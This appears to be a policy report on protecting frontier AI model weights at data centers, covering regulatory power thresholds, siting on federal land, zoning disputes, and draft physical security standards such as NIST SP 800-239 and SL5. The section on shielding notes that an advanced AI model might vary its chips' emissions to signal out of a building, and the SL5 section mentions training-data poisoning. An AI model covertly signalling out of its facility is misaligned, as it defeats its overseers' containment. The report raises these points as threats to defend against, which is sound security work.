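If each accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, a 25-megawatt site can run about 16,700 accelerators (25,000 kilowatts divided by 1.5). Nvidia's B200 draws 1 kilowatt at peak by itself, according to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*.

Those chips can train a very large model. If each completes 10^15 useful operations per second, the site completes about 1.7 × 10^19 per second and reaches 10^26 operations in roughly 70 days. A site half that size would need about 140 days, so a power threshold limits the speed of training more than the size of the model. IFP notes that developers have often trained for longer on smaller clusters, but expects this approach to reach its limits soon. A threshold near 25 megawatts should therefore cover most sites that train frontier models in one place.

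Storing a trained model takes far less power. A model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte if each number is stored in one byte. A single server with eight B200 accelerators has about 1.44 terabytes of memory (about 180 gigabytes each), which is enough to hold the model and leave some room for the data it needs while answering requests.

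At 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, that server draws 12 kilowatts. The 25-megawatt threshold is about 2,100 times higher, and even Britain's 1-megawatt threshold is more than 80 times higher. A 5-terabyte model would need four such servers, or 48 kilowatts, which is about one dense AI rack. A thief needs only one copy of the model, which fits on far fewer servers than it takes to serve millions of users. A backup copy on storage drives needs no accelerators, so even the one-GPU test could miss it.

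### The definitions on five test cases

The following cases use assumed sizes:

- a 300-megawatt campus where one company trains a frontier model
- a 3-megawatt site that serves a closed frontier model to customers
- one 40-kilowatt rack with a closed frontier model, in a 15-megawatt colocation building where every other server does ordinary work
- four 20-megawatt sites in different states that train one frontier model together
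- a 60-megawatt site that runs only openly published weights

| Test | Training campus | Small inference site | One rack in a shared hall | Training over four sites | Open-weight site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW or more | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| 1 MW or more | Covered | Covered | Whole building covered | Covered | Covered |
| At least one GPU | Covered | Covered | Whole building covered | Covered | Covered |
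| 20% AI use | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Capable model held there | Covered once the model passes the test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered unless the rule exempts open weights |
| Designation | Likely | Only if the official knows | Only if the official knows | Likely, if the official knows the sites work together | Official's choice |

The training campus would be covered under any of the tests, but a capability test may cover it too late. An owner knows a site's planned power years before it opens, but nobody can measure a model's capability until at least part of its training is done. The SL5 draft starts with requirements such as facility construction because developers cannot meet them at short notice. If a capability test were the only trigger, the rule might not require thicker walls or shielded rooms until after the building was finished.

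The small inference site and the single rack cause the opposite problem, since their power indicates little about what they hold. Lowering the threshold to 1 megawatt would reach both, but in the shared hall the duty would fall on the building's operator, who may not know that one tenant has a frontier model. Hundreds of servers that don't need such close guarding would also trigger the duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* more precisely covers any facility "or portion thereof" specifically designed, configured or modified for AI. A security rule with similar wording could cover the tenant's cage and leave out the rest of the hall.

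Britain's higher threshold for enterprise sites also creates a gap. A company that used an 8-megawatt site only for its own AI research could argue that the site was exempt as an enterprise data center. Yet the SL5 draft expects the most valuable models to get more of their value from the developer's internal research than from customers. The exemption makes sense in a rule about continuity, because an outage at such a site would mostly hurt its owner, but it would be a mistake to copy it into a rule against theft.

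A power threshold covers the 60-megawatt site even when the weights it hosts are openly published and there is no secret model to steal. S.5061's definition also makes no exception for open weights. That is sensible for testing a model's dangers before release, but not for guarding copies afterwards. A duty to keep the site running may still be worthwhile if a hospital relies on it.

A rule could avoid these errors by combining a power test with a capability test. The power test would determine which planned sites must register and prepare for strong security, since the utility can confirm a site's power figure. The capability test would determine which sites must meet the strictest requirements, and developers would have to report every building that held a copy of a covered model's weights. Officials would then learn about the small site and the rack from the developer instead of trying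 to find them by their electricity use. But a developer could leave a building off its list, and a 12-kilowatt server would be very hard for anyone else to notice.

### Splitting a site to stay under the line

Any threshold gives owners a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a security rule begins at 25 megawatts and a company plans a 30-megawatt inference site. It could build two 15-megawatt sites instead, and neither would be covered. An inference site is easy to split because separate groups of servers can answer separate users. Splitting would also make the weights easier to steal, because there would be a full copy in each of two lightly protected buildings instead of in one well-protected building. A training site is harder to split because its chips must constantly exchange results.

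S.4727 makes it harder to avoid a power threshold by splitting up a data center, because it adds together the power of "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". S.4214 uses the same phrase but adds up only sites with the same owner or operator, including companies under common control, so a developer could not escape the rule by giving each half of a campus to a different subsidiary. S.5054 has no such language in its 25-megawatt test, so a developer could argue that two 20-megawatt buildings on one campus are separate data centers.

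Neither S.4727 nor S.4214 defines "connected." If a network link is enough, the four training sites count as one 80-megawatt facility, but under S.4727 almost any two AI data centers with an internet connection could also count as a single facility. If sites must share land, pipes or power lines, the four sites count as separate facilities. A security rule could avoid this problem by treating sites as one facility when they train the same model or exchange its weights.

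The SL5 draft takes a similar approach and extends its requirements to every facility linked to the protected network, even a remote office. It allows training to use several buildings, but each "weight enclave" must be within a single building. A weight enclave is the isolated group of computers with direct access to covered weights. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft concedes that this might make training across distant sites impossible, but it speculates that some kinds of training could work with one physical delivery of updates per day. The restriction could affect the largest clusters of 2030, which IFP expects to span several data centers, possibly in different places.

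Design-based tests also have a loophole. Under S.4214, an owner could avoid both design tests at a site of any size by putting one 12-kilowatt server in each rack, wiring the racks for less than 20 kilowatts and cooling them with air. The site would need more floor space and longer cables, but only the vague "at scale" wording would still cover it.

A developer could not avoid a rule by splitting its computing among several buildings if the rule measured the whole company. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending. Its large tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. A developer's tier doesn't depend on how many buildings it uses, but it also doesn't indicate which buildings need guards. Singapore's revenue threshold can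 cover an important service that uses little power, though a site used only for research may have no revenue from users.

### How fast thresholds age

A fixed power threshold exempts more computing each year as chips become more efficient. If the work done per watt doubled every two years, a site just under a 25-megawatt threshold could do eight times as much computing after six years. The threshold would then have to fall to about 3 megawatts to cover sites with the same computing capacity as before.

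A threshold based on chip count becomes outdated even faster when each new chip is larger and more powerful. IFP projects about one million accelerators on 5 gigawatts in 2030, which works out to 5 kilowatts each. A threshold of 16,700 accelerators equals 25 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, but at 5 kilowatts each it would exempt sites of up to about 83 megawatts.

A fixed threshold for training compute, by contrast, covers more models over time. As developers get more computing power, models trained with 10^26 operations become ordinary. A fixed capability threshold would have the same problem, because open-weight models keep catching up with older closed ones.

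A rule with a very high threshold can cover no facilities at first. In early 2025, IFP proposed 5-gigawatt zones, about 50 times the size of the largest AI cluster at the time. That size suited a plan to attract new construction, but a security rule with the same threshold would not have applied to any existing data center.

It therefore matters who can change the number. The UK government plans to adjust its scope as technology and risks change, and the board in S.5061 would reassess its own capability tests. Under the bill with the 10^26 threshold, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update reports that it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Congress can be slow even when a proposal is popular. Broadband Breakfast reported that the House passed H.R. 9340 by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

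## Rules on where such facilities may be built

Location rules have three main purposes. Some draw builders to land that a government has chosen, usually because power is available there. Others keep data centers away from homes because of noise, water use and electricity bills. A few proposals would put data centers where attackers would have trouble reaching them or where an attack would kill fewer people. Most American activity so far serves the first two purposes and does little to protect models.

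### Federal land in return for security

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. These are data centers able to develop a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. The security terms were a condition of the lease. A company that wanted the land would have to:

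- follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which would cover everything at the site, including model weights
- sign an agreement with the Commerce Department on joint research and risk evaluations of the models developed, run or stored there
- report who financed the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds
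- help the government use AI for national security, including by giving it access to models on terms no worse than market rates.

The company would also pay fair market rent and match its electricity use each hour with new clean power. Bidders had to propose security measures, including rules on which people and materials could enter, and the departments had to consider these measures when choosing winners.

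These terms were less strict than they appear. The order contained no security standard and directed NIST to choose from existing ones. The departments had to impose the terms only where they considered this consistent with their powers and the public interest. The order also covered only companies that had a contract with one of the two departments. If a property company leased the land and rented its halls to an AI developer, it would owe the government evaluations of models it did not own. It could meet that obligation only by writing the same duty into the developer's rental contract.

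President Trump's July 2025 order revoked Biden's order. The White House kept the offer of federal land but dropped the security terms. The Interior and Energy departments are to offer sites, and the Defense Department may lease land on its bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". That condition lets the department protect its bases but sets no security standard for a lessee's servers or model weights. Departments may still write security terms into a lease.

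| | Biden's order (January 2025) | Trump's order (July 2025) | Special Compute Zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies get | Federal land | Federal land, faster permits, possible finance | Faster permits, help with power plants |
| Power source | New clean power | Any, including gas and coal | Any |
| Security standard | Existing standards picked by NIST | None | A list of existing standards, plus government help |
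| Status | Revoked | In force | Think tank proposal |

IFP also wanted a new order, but one different from Trump's. It argued that Biden's order lacked a full plan to speed up permits, ruled out gas turbines by requiring clean power, and set security terms too weak to stop capable states. Trump's order addressed the permit and power problems but weakened the security terms.

The builders, operators and users of data centers in IFP's Special Compute Zones would all have to meet security requirements, including the top level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors and the strictest federal rules for unclassified cloud services. IFP concedes that these requirements would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants intelligence agencies to advise on weaknesses, screen staff, track equipment shipments and stage test attacks. IFP cites the CHIPS Act as a precedent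 for enforcement. The act subsidizes chip factories and lets the Commerce Department take money back from companies that break the subsidy conditions.

A security condition of this kind works only while the benefit is hard to get elsewhere. Suppose early access to power in a zone is worth $400 million to a developer and the required security costs $250 million. The developer accepts. If another agency then offers land and quick permits worth $350 million with no security terms, the zone's benefit is only $50 million greater, which doesn't cover the cost of the security, so the developer takes the other offer. Trump's order creates such an alternative. A later government that wanted security commitments would need to offer something better or withdraw the offer that has no security terms.

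### What companies had obtained by late 2026

In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers. It then invited bids for four of them, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah. The invitations went out between September and October 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, so all four came after Trump revoked the security terms. The Idaho offer covered up to 100,000 acres, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*.

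| Site | Company | Planned size | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy Department) | Group led by SoftBank, with the utility AEP | 10 GW | Partnership announced, March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy Department) | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen, July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy Department) | Amentum | 1 GW | Chosen for lease talks, July 2026 |
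| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Chosen for lease talks, March 2026 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Chosen for lease talks, March 2026 |
| Nine further Army offers | None yet | Varies | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |
| Townsite, Nevada (Bureau of Land Management) | Townsite Solar 2 | Four buildings on 81 acres | Approval given, then withdrawn |

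Several of these deals are not yet final. The NNSA has selected Amentum but has not made a final lease award, and any lease still depends on permits and on safety and security reviews, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* also describes lease terms that the parties have yet to settle. Public accounts of all these projects give acreage, power capacity and investment sums, but no standard for protecting model weights.

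In November 2026, the Army offered 25-year leases on nine bases. The most specific duty it has announced for developers concerns electricity. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army prefers power plants built together with data centers and will reject proposals for a data center alone. The developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026). This requirement does not protect against theft. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department restricts foreign ownership of tenants, according to the contract-notice site Sweetspot. That restriction resembles one of Biden's terms, but it does not cover how tenants guard their servers.

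A location on a military base may suggest more protection than a tenant gets. TechRadar's *The US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' land* reports that private developers will fully control the Army data centers, from funding to daily operation. Soldiers at the main gate might stop an intruder, but they would not notice an employee copying the weights or a remote hacker.

Paducah shows why the timing of security terms matters. Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the space when it won the former uranium plant site, which is to get 2 gigawatts of gas power and 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). If the lease sets no security standard, Brookfield must design the buildings without knowing whether they will hold frontier model weights. Adding strong protection later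 would cost more, and the government would have no clear right under the lease to demand it.

### The Townsite approval and its reversal

The Townsite project in Nevada got federal approval first, and then lost it. In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), an Interior Department agency that manages much of the West's public land, allowed Townsite Solar 2 to build a solar farm near Boulder City. The company later decided it wanted a data center. It told KTNV that it had sent plans to BLM and the city in January 2025, according to the station's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight*. The city's planning commission rejected the version on city land.

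KUNC's *Nevada city dubs itself a test case for data centers* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved a data center on 81 acres of federal desert on June 26, 2026. BLM did so without a new public comment period or environmental study because it considered a data center "essentially like" a solar farm. According to Heatmap's *How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar Farm Into a Data Center*, its reasons included that both would occupy the same acreage, take about as long to build and stand less than 30 feet high. In The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land*, a former BLM official called the approval unprecedented in his experience.

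In September, the Interior Department's appeals board found the two projects "fundamentally dissimilar" and concluded that BLM had probably broken federal environmental law. BLM then asked the board to set the approval aside so that the agency could review the application again. According to KTNV's *Bureau of Land Management asks court to revisit Boulder City data center*, Boulder City opposed this request because BLM had not promised an environmental assessment or a role for the city, and because granting it would lift the order that was holding up construction. BLM withdrew the approval before the board gave a final ruling.

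BLM may still approve the Townsite data center. A BLM employee, who spoke to KTNV anonymously, called the new review "lip service" and expected approval. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, counted at least 17 pending applications for data centers on public land across six Western states.

### Who has the legal power

Cities and counties zone private land using power they get from the state, which can expand or shrink that power or overrule their decisions. In September 2026, for example, the governor of Texas directed the state's environmental commission to stop all permits that data centers were seeking, which could keep a project from starting even if the county supported it.

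The Constitution's Property Clause lets Congress make rules for federal land, and the Supremacy Clause puts federal law above conflicting state and local law. A county's setback rule therefore cannot block a data center that federal law allows on an Army base. But some state laws can still apply on federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed that federal law displaced state land-use planning there but treated limits on environmental damage as a separate matter. A private data center on leased federal land might be exempt from zoning but still have to meet a state's pollution limits.

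Townsite fits this pattern. Boulder City could reject the project on its own land but had no veto over the federal plot. A federal rule on environmental review stopped the project. The main law governing BLM's land also calls for the agency to consult local governments before it decides. Nada Culver, a former deputy head of BLM, told Heatmap that this duty "sits at the heart" of the law. City officials say BLM never contacted them. Representative Dina Titus has introduced a bill that would require a new environmental process before any agency turned an existing BLM permit into permission for a data center. The No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act would go further and ban large AI data centers from federally managed land.

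States and cities also control services that a federal site may need. Kentucky's utility regulators must approve the power agreement for Paducah. Boulder City's manager warned that the city might have to provide police, fire and emergency services for Townsite without the estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes that a site on city land would bring. The last payment to BLM that the developer has disclosed for the federal plot was $1,207.67, in 2023. Townsite says its project would cost the city nothing and has offered a fund to lower residents' electric bills.

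#### Could the Defense Production Act override zoning?

IFP suggests another route for private land, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support and direct industries that national defense depends on. The government can use some powers under Title III, which covers loans and purchases, "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP reads this as a possible way to set aside state and local restrictions, including zoning, for data centers that receive Title III support.

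The wording gives IFP's argument some support, but a clause that frees an agency from limits on its own loans does not obviously free the borrower from a city's building rules. Courts have usually wanted clear words from Congress before they let federal law displace local control of land. IFP's argument for judicial deference relies on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a case about environmental review of a Navy facility. IFP accepts that the power has limits and notes that projects under the act have so far gone through environmental review.

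Even a successful claim would cover only projects with federal support, so a company that paid for everything itself would still need local approval. One advantage for security policy is that the government could attach security terms to the same loan that carried the exemption. However, the exemption would also mean asking a town to give up its say over a building whose contents the government might refuse to discuss.

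### Keeping data centers away from homes

Many builders would like to avoid local votes because new data centers are unpopular. Roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area in an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll, a 12 percent rise in about four months, according to Cook. People under 30 were the most opposed. KTNV reports that in a September Pew survey, 60 percent of respondents would not be comfortable with a new data center operating nearby, and 54 percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January.

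The two polls agree closely despite their different wording. But both are about a hypothetical building, so they do not show how people would vote on a specific site that came with an offer of jobs and tax revenue. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) promises about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah but only 600 permanent ones, so a town's view could easily change once the builders leave.

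Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a buffer of 2,500 feet, just under half a mile, between data centers and homes. A square site of 81 acres, the size of Townsite, is about 1,880 feet on each side, and the buffer around it would cover roughly another 880 acres. The owner would not need to buy that land, but nobody could be living on it when the project sought approval. A square parcel as large as the one at Fort Bliss could contain the whole buffer and still leave about 175 acres for buildings. The rule would favor very large sites over small ones and exclude most city buildings like those colocation firms use. Some of the Army's parcels could also fail it, since TechRadar reports that they include areas within half a mile of housing.

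Buffers address complaints about noise much better than complaints about water and electricity. Over open ground, sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A cooling plant that produces 70 decibels at 100 feet, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, would produce around 42 at 2,500 feet, which is closer to a quiet library. But a data center half a mile further away may still draw on the same aquifer and raise bills for the same utility's customers. A limit on noise at the nearest home, together with rules on water and power costs, would address each complaint more directly.

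Several states have taken that approach. In September 2026 California's governor signed seven bills that, according to KTNV, protect consumers from higher electricity costs and track how much energy and water data centers use. Neither aim requires a minimum distance. Nevada's governor instead required developers who want a tax break to meet conditions that include following local water standards and paying the full cost of serving the site, so that other customers do not pay it.

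### Choosing sites for security

Neither federal plan for AI sites treated remoteness as a form of protection. Biden's order listed ten features that the departments should look for, such as suitable ground, high-voltage lines and fast telecommunications. One was closeness to communities that wanted a data center. Only the tenth concerned national security, and its purpose was to keep data centers from harming other security interests, for example by interfering with a military base. IFP would also choose sites for its zones based on power supply, favoring old coal plants, nuclear sites and places with good geothermal resources.

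*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, makes the best-known argument for remote sites. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missiles. They recommend that states build large AI data centers in remote areas, much as the nuclear powers placed missile silos away from major cities, so that a strike would not endanger a city.

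Building a data center in a remote place would protect the neighbors but not the data center. It may even make an attack more likely, because a government may be more willing to bomb a desert than a suburb. Hendrycks and his coauthors can accept that, since their plan relies on each side being able to disable the other's most threatening projects. An owner who wants the site to survive would want to make an attack less likely. Regulators who write a security rule requiring "remote" sites would need to decide which of these aims it serves.

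Standoff distance, the gap between a building and the nearest point an attacker can reach with a vehicle, is more clearly protective. Blast pressure falls quickly with distance. Engineers estimate safe distances with a cube-root rule, under which a bomb eight times as heavy produces the same pressure about twice as far away, so a modest increase in empty land can offset a much larger truck bomb. Distance also weakens the stray signals that chips give off, which makes eavesdropping from outside the fence harder. Distance offers little protection against drones, as the attacks on Amazon's Gulf sites showed.

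A noise buffer will not necessarily provide this standoff. Khanna's buffer applies only to homes, so it could contain a road or warehouse where an attacker could park. For security, the operator must control who enters the land, usually by owning or leasing it. An owner who bought enough land for security would often satisfy the neighbors as well.

American law already considers distance from military sites, but mainly to keep foreign owners away from bases. A federal committee, CFIUS, can review certain foreign purchases of land near listed installations. In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a Chinese-owned company, to sell land in Wyoming that it used for cryptocurrency mining, because the land was within a mile of an Air Force base that controls nuclear missiles. Private data centers elsewhere have no such review zone around them. Congress could add the most sensitive AI sites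 to the list of places where CFIUS reviews nearby purchases, although publishing that list would identify them to attackers.

### Remote sites and concentration

A remote campus has fewer passers-by, and guards can watch the approaches from further away. It also puts a lot of computing capacity in one place. According to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, Portsmouth would hold a 10-gigawatt data center. That is twice the minimum IFP proposed for a single cluster in its zones.

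Spreading a model across several sites makes it less likely that the owner will lose all its computing at once, but more likely that someone will steal the weights. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed and, separately, a 1 percent chance of having its weights stolen. An owner with one site has a 1 percent chance each year of losing all its computing. With five independent sites, the chance of losing them all at once is negligible, but because each site holds a full copy of the weights, the yearly chance of theft rises to almost 5 percent.

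The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently and are equally well guarded. But two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE failed together, so sites need to be far apart. One large campus can also afford better guards than five small ones, which would further reduce its risk of theft. A sensible rule might concentrate the newest weights at a few well-guarded sites and allow wider copying once open-weight models have caught up.

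Building a data center far from its users adds little delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip to a site 1,500 kilometers away takes about 15 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice this delay, though it might affect a system that must react at once, such as a robot's controls. The bigger weakness is that a remote site may have only one or two fiber routes, which a saboteur could cut far from any guard.

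Moving staff to a remote site is harder than moving data there. Strict protection requires guards, technicians and people to supervise visitors at every hour, and a desert site must attract them or bring them in. The site also relies on distant fire crews and police. Boulder City's complaint about emergency services is partly about money, but it also bears on security, because a data center that depends on a small town's fire department has to plan for the time before the department arrives.

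### What neighbors and attackers learn

Protesters have asked for more openness about planned data centers. Senator Warner's S.5054 would provide some by requiring energy and water data, including details such as backup power. Residents could then check a company's promises about water and prepare for the noise and exhaust of diesel generators.

An attacker could use some of the same information. If a site can run for 48 hours without the grid, an attacker who knows this also knows that the power must stay off for longer than that to shut the site down. The location of the fuel tanks would be even more useful, and a record of hourly power use might show when a large training run was under way.

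Much of this is already public. State air permits often list a site's diesel generators, satellite images show cooling equipment, and the developers of Paducah have announced the capacity of their batteries. The Army has said publicly that its sites must support a base for 14 days. Residents would learn a lot from annual totals for water and electricity, which would add little to what a capable state can find out.

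The federal category of "critical electric infrastructure information", which Biden's order also used, is a model for separating the two kinds of information. It restricts engineering details of the grid that would help someone plan an attack, but not the general location of a facility. A similar rule for data centers could make public their yearly energy and water use, the number of generators and their emissions. The operator would disclose wiring plans, fuel stocks and hourly power use only to a regulator and local fire crews.

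Secrecy can also be abused. IFP suggests that agencies could classify the environmental reviews of sensitive projects, and lists as an advantage that opponents would find it harder to challenge them in court. Classification might hide a real weakness from a foreign intelligence service, but it could also be used to hide a bad water plan from a town. At Townsite, residents learned of the approval only after BLM had granted it, and the appeal that followed exposed a decision that the Interior Department's own board could not defend.

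## What a physical security standard would require

A government that attaches security terms to land, permits or contracts needs a written standard for companies to follow. Biden's revoked order told NIST to pick from existing standards, and IFP's Special Compute Zones would rely on a list of them. Both plans assume that these standards suit AI data centers.

### Where existing standards fall short

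The Foundation for American Innovation examined that assumption in its February 2026 survey. The survey covered the security standards companies use most, including NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems, and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Many of their controls remain useful, but the Foundation concluded that the standards were not written with AI training in mind.

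Most security tools inspect data as it enters or leaves a data center. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between accelerators inside the building, over connections that have no points where a tool could inspect or block it. The systems that administrators use to restart and update servers also pose a greater risk, because an attacker who takes over one may reach the whole cluster.

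The think tank also found too little in existing standards about protecting checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that a developer saves at intervals so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out weeks of work. These copies are a security risk because they are portable.

Buyers can't easily demand more secure hardware, since only a few companies sell it. Responding to an attack is expensive. If an hour on one accelerator is worth $2, a developer that shuts down a 25-megawatt site with 16,700 accelerators to investigate an alarm loses about $800,000 a day. The survey's remaining gap is in physical security, where data center standards outside classified work rarely include enough protection against the stray signals that equipment gives off.

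Until someone writes a dedicated standard, the think tank recommends starting with SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a list of additions and changes for AI training. The think tank studied only training sites with one owner and one tenant, so its findings do not show who should carry out each control in a shared building or how to protect a site where models respond to requests from the public.

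### NIST's draft covers the computers but not the building

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. IAPS has recommended that NIST's Computer Security Division write one with CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST published a first draft, SP 800-239, with one author from each on July 27, 2026, and took public comments until September 25. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), treats the draft as carrying out the Action Plan's call. The draft does so only in part, because it covers only the computing environment.

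*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides that environment into four zones and lists the threats to each: the computers, the data storage, the access zone that connects them to the outside, and the management zone from which administrators run everything. One threat is an attack on the small processor on a server's main board that lets administrators control the machine remotely. This processor works independently of the operating system, so an attacker who takes it over can plant code that survives even when the owner wipes the drives and reinstalls all the software.

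Guo and Tomlinson's recommendations include logging every request to a model, checking each user and device continuously, and requiring a person to approve critical actions such as releasing a model. These are sensible, but they aren't yet specific enough for an owner to know exactly what to install or an inspector to know what to check. For example, Guo and Tomlinson note that a high-security site can limit how fast data passes through its gateways, but they don't propose a limit. They describe their work as a foundation for later guidelines.

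The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, suppliers, staff, and the control systems for power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson assign these to separate work that is still under way, and give no date for it. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a discussion of facility construction and physical security, a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data center security standard, and a talk by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on "AI705", an overlay for secure work areas. Until NIST publishes guidance on buildings, its draft can't serve alone as the security standard for a lease or a permit.

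### The SL5 draft and the attacker it assumes

Much more specific building requirements come from outside the government. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that Thiergart co-leads, brings together AI developers, data center operators, chip companies and government specialists. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Contributors include security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the task force cautions that they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

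The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. For example, NIST's control PE-3(8) requires access control vestibules (small rooms between two sets of interlocking doors) at locations that each organization chooses. The SL5 draft requires them at every entrance to and exit from the protected area. It adapts 43 controls in this way and adds construction rules that have no equivalent in NIST's catalogue.

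Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, so a company could meet every requirement in it and still fall short of SL5. The task force plans to build the complete standard on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

The assumed attacker is the strongest on RAND's scale, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The task force mainly has in mind a developer whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a developer has to protect its research as well as its model weights. It also has to protect the data that goes into its models, which an attacker could poison, and the models' outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

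### Building the protected rooms

The SL5 draft's construction rules draw on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The draft calls the protected areas Red Zones. Any computer with a network path to the protected information must be inside a Red Zone, including a researcher's workstation in another city.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier that muffles sound. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must stay shut and be shielded. Ducts, pipes and power cables must not leave a gap in the barrier. Sensors must cover every entry point and detect movement inside.

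Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. Weights in the memory of a running server can't be locked in a container, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply. A vehicle averaging 60 kilometers per hour covers 5 kilometers in that time. A campus that depended on police from a town 30 kilometers away would miss the limit, and its owner would have to pay for a response force at the site.

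Everyone entering a Red Zone must pass through a vestibule with sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first. Two authorized people must be present at all times. Only staff with the highest of the draft's five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, so a chip maker's repair technician would need constant supervision.

These rules make routine repairs slower. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware at the largest AI sites fails every day and sometimes every hour. Keeping one pair of technicians on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires more than eight full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A large site would need several pairs.

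One weakness in the construction rules is that owners don't all have to follow the same ones. An owner who worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys may apply a different part of ICD 705 from one who also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas. The draft doesn't specify which rules belong to each part, so two companies could build quite different rooms and both claim to follow the standard. The task force also thinks ICD 705 may need an update for AI data centers, which could be the purpose of AI705.

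### Shielding against stray signals

Electronics give off radio waves as they run, and the power they draw varies slightly. An eavesdropper may be able to use these signals to work out what a chip is calculating. A Red Zone therefore needs radio shielding and equipment that smooths its power supply. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones there.

Racks that process the most sensitive models need a second layer of shielding, an enclosure that weakens signals by 100 decibels across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. That leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. In open air, where radio power falls with the square of the distance, an eavesdropper would have to move 100,000 times farther away to lose as much. The task force also wants the enclosures because an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its chips' emissions to send messages out of the building.

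Such shielding is hard to combine with dense computing. A 100-megawatt site whose racks draw 50 kilowatts each would need up to 2,000 of these enclosures. Each would have to release 50 kilowatts of heat and admit data cables and cooling pipes without letting signals escape through the openings.

Nobody outside the chip makers and perhaps some intelligence agencies seems to know whether AI data centers need this much shielding. The task force lists the required strength as an open question. IAPS found that private chip designs make it hard for independent researchers to measure the leaks. A government could pay for those measurements before requiring thousands of shielded racks, which might be much cheaper if they needed 60 decibels of shielding instead of 100.

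### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The protected computers form what the draft calls the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, but data traveling between them must pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

The task force isn't sure that anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a capable state, even with several encryption devices. Only the government and its contractors can get the strongest devices, which the National Security Agency certifies. A developer may therefore need a government contract to get them, and the government could offer that access in return for security commitments.

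Weight enclaves, which hold the models, are inside this network and have stricter rules. Their traffic must travel through hardened, alarmed conduit whenever it leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. Ordinary rooms for secret intelligence need such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

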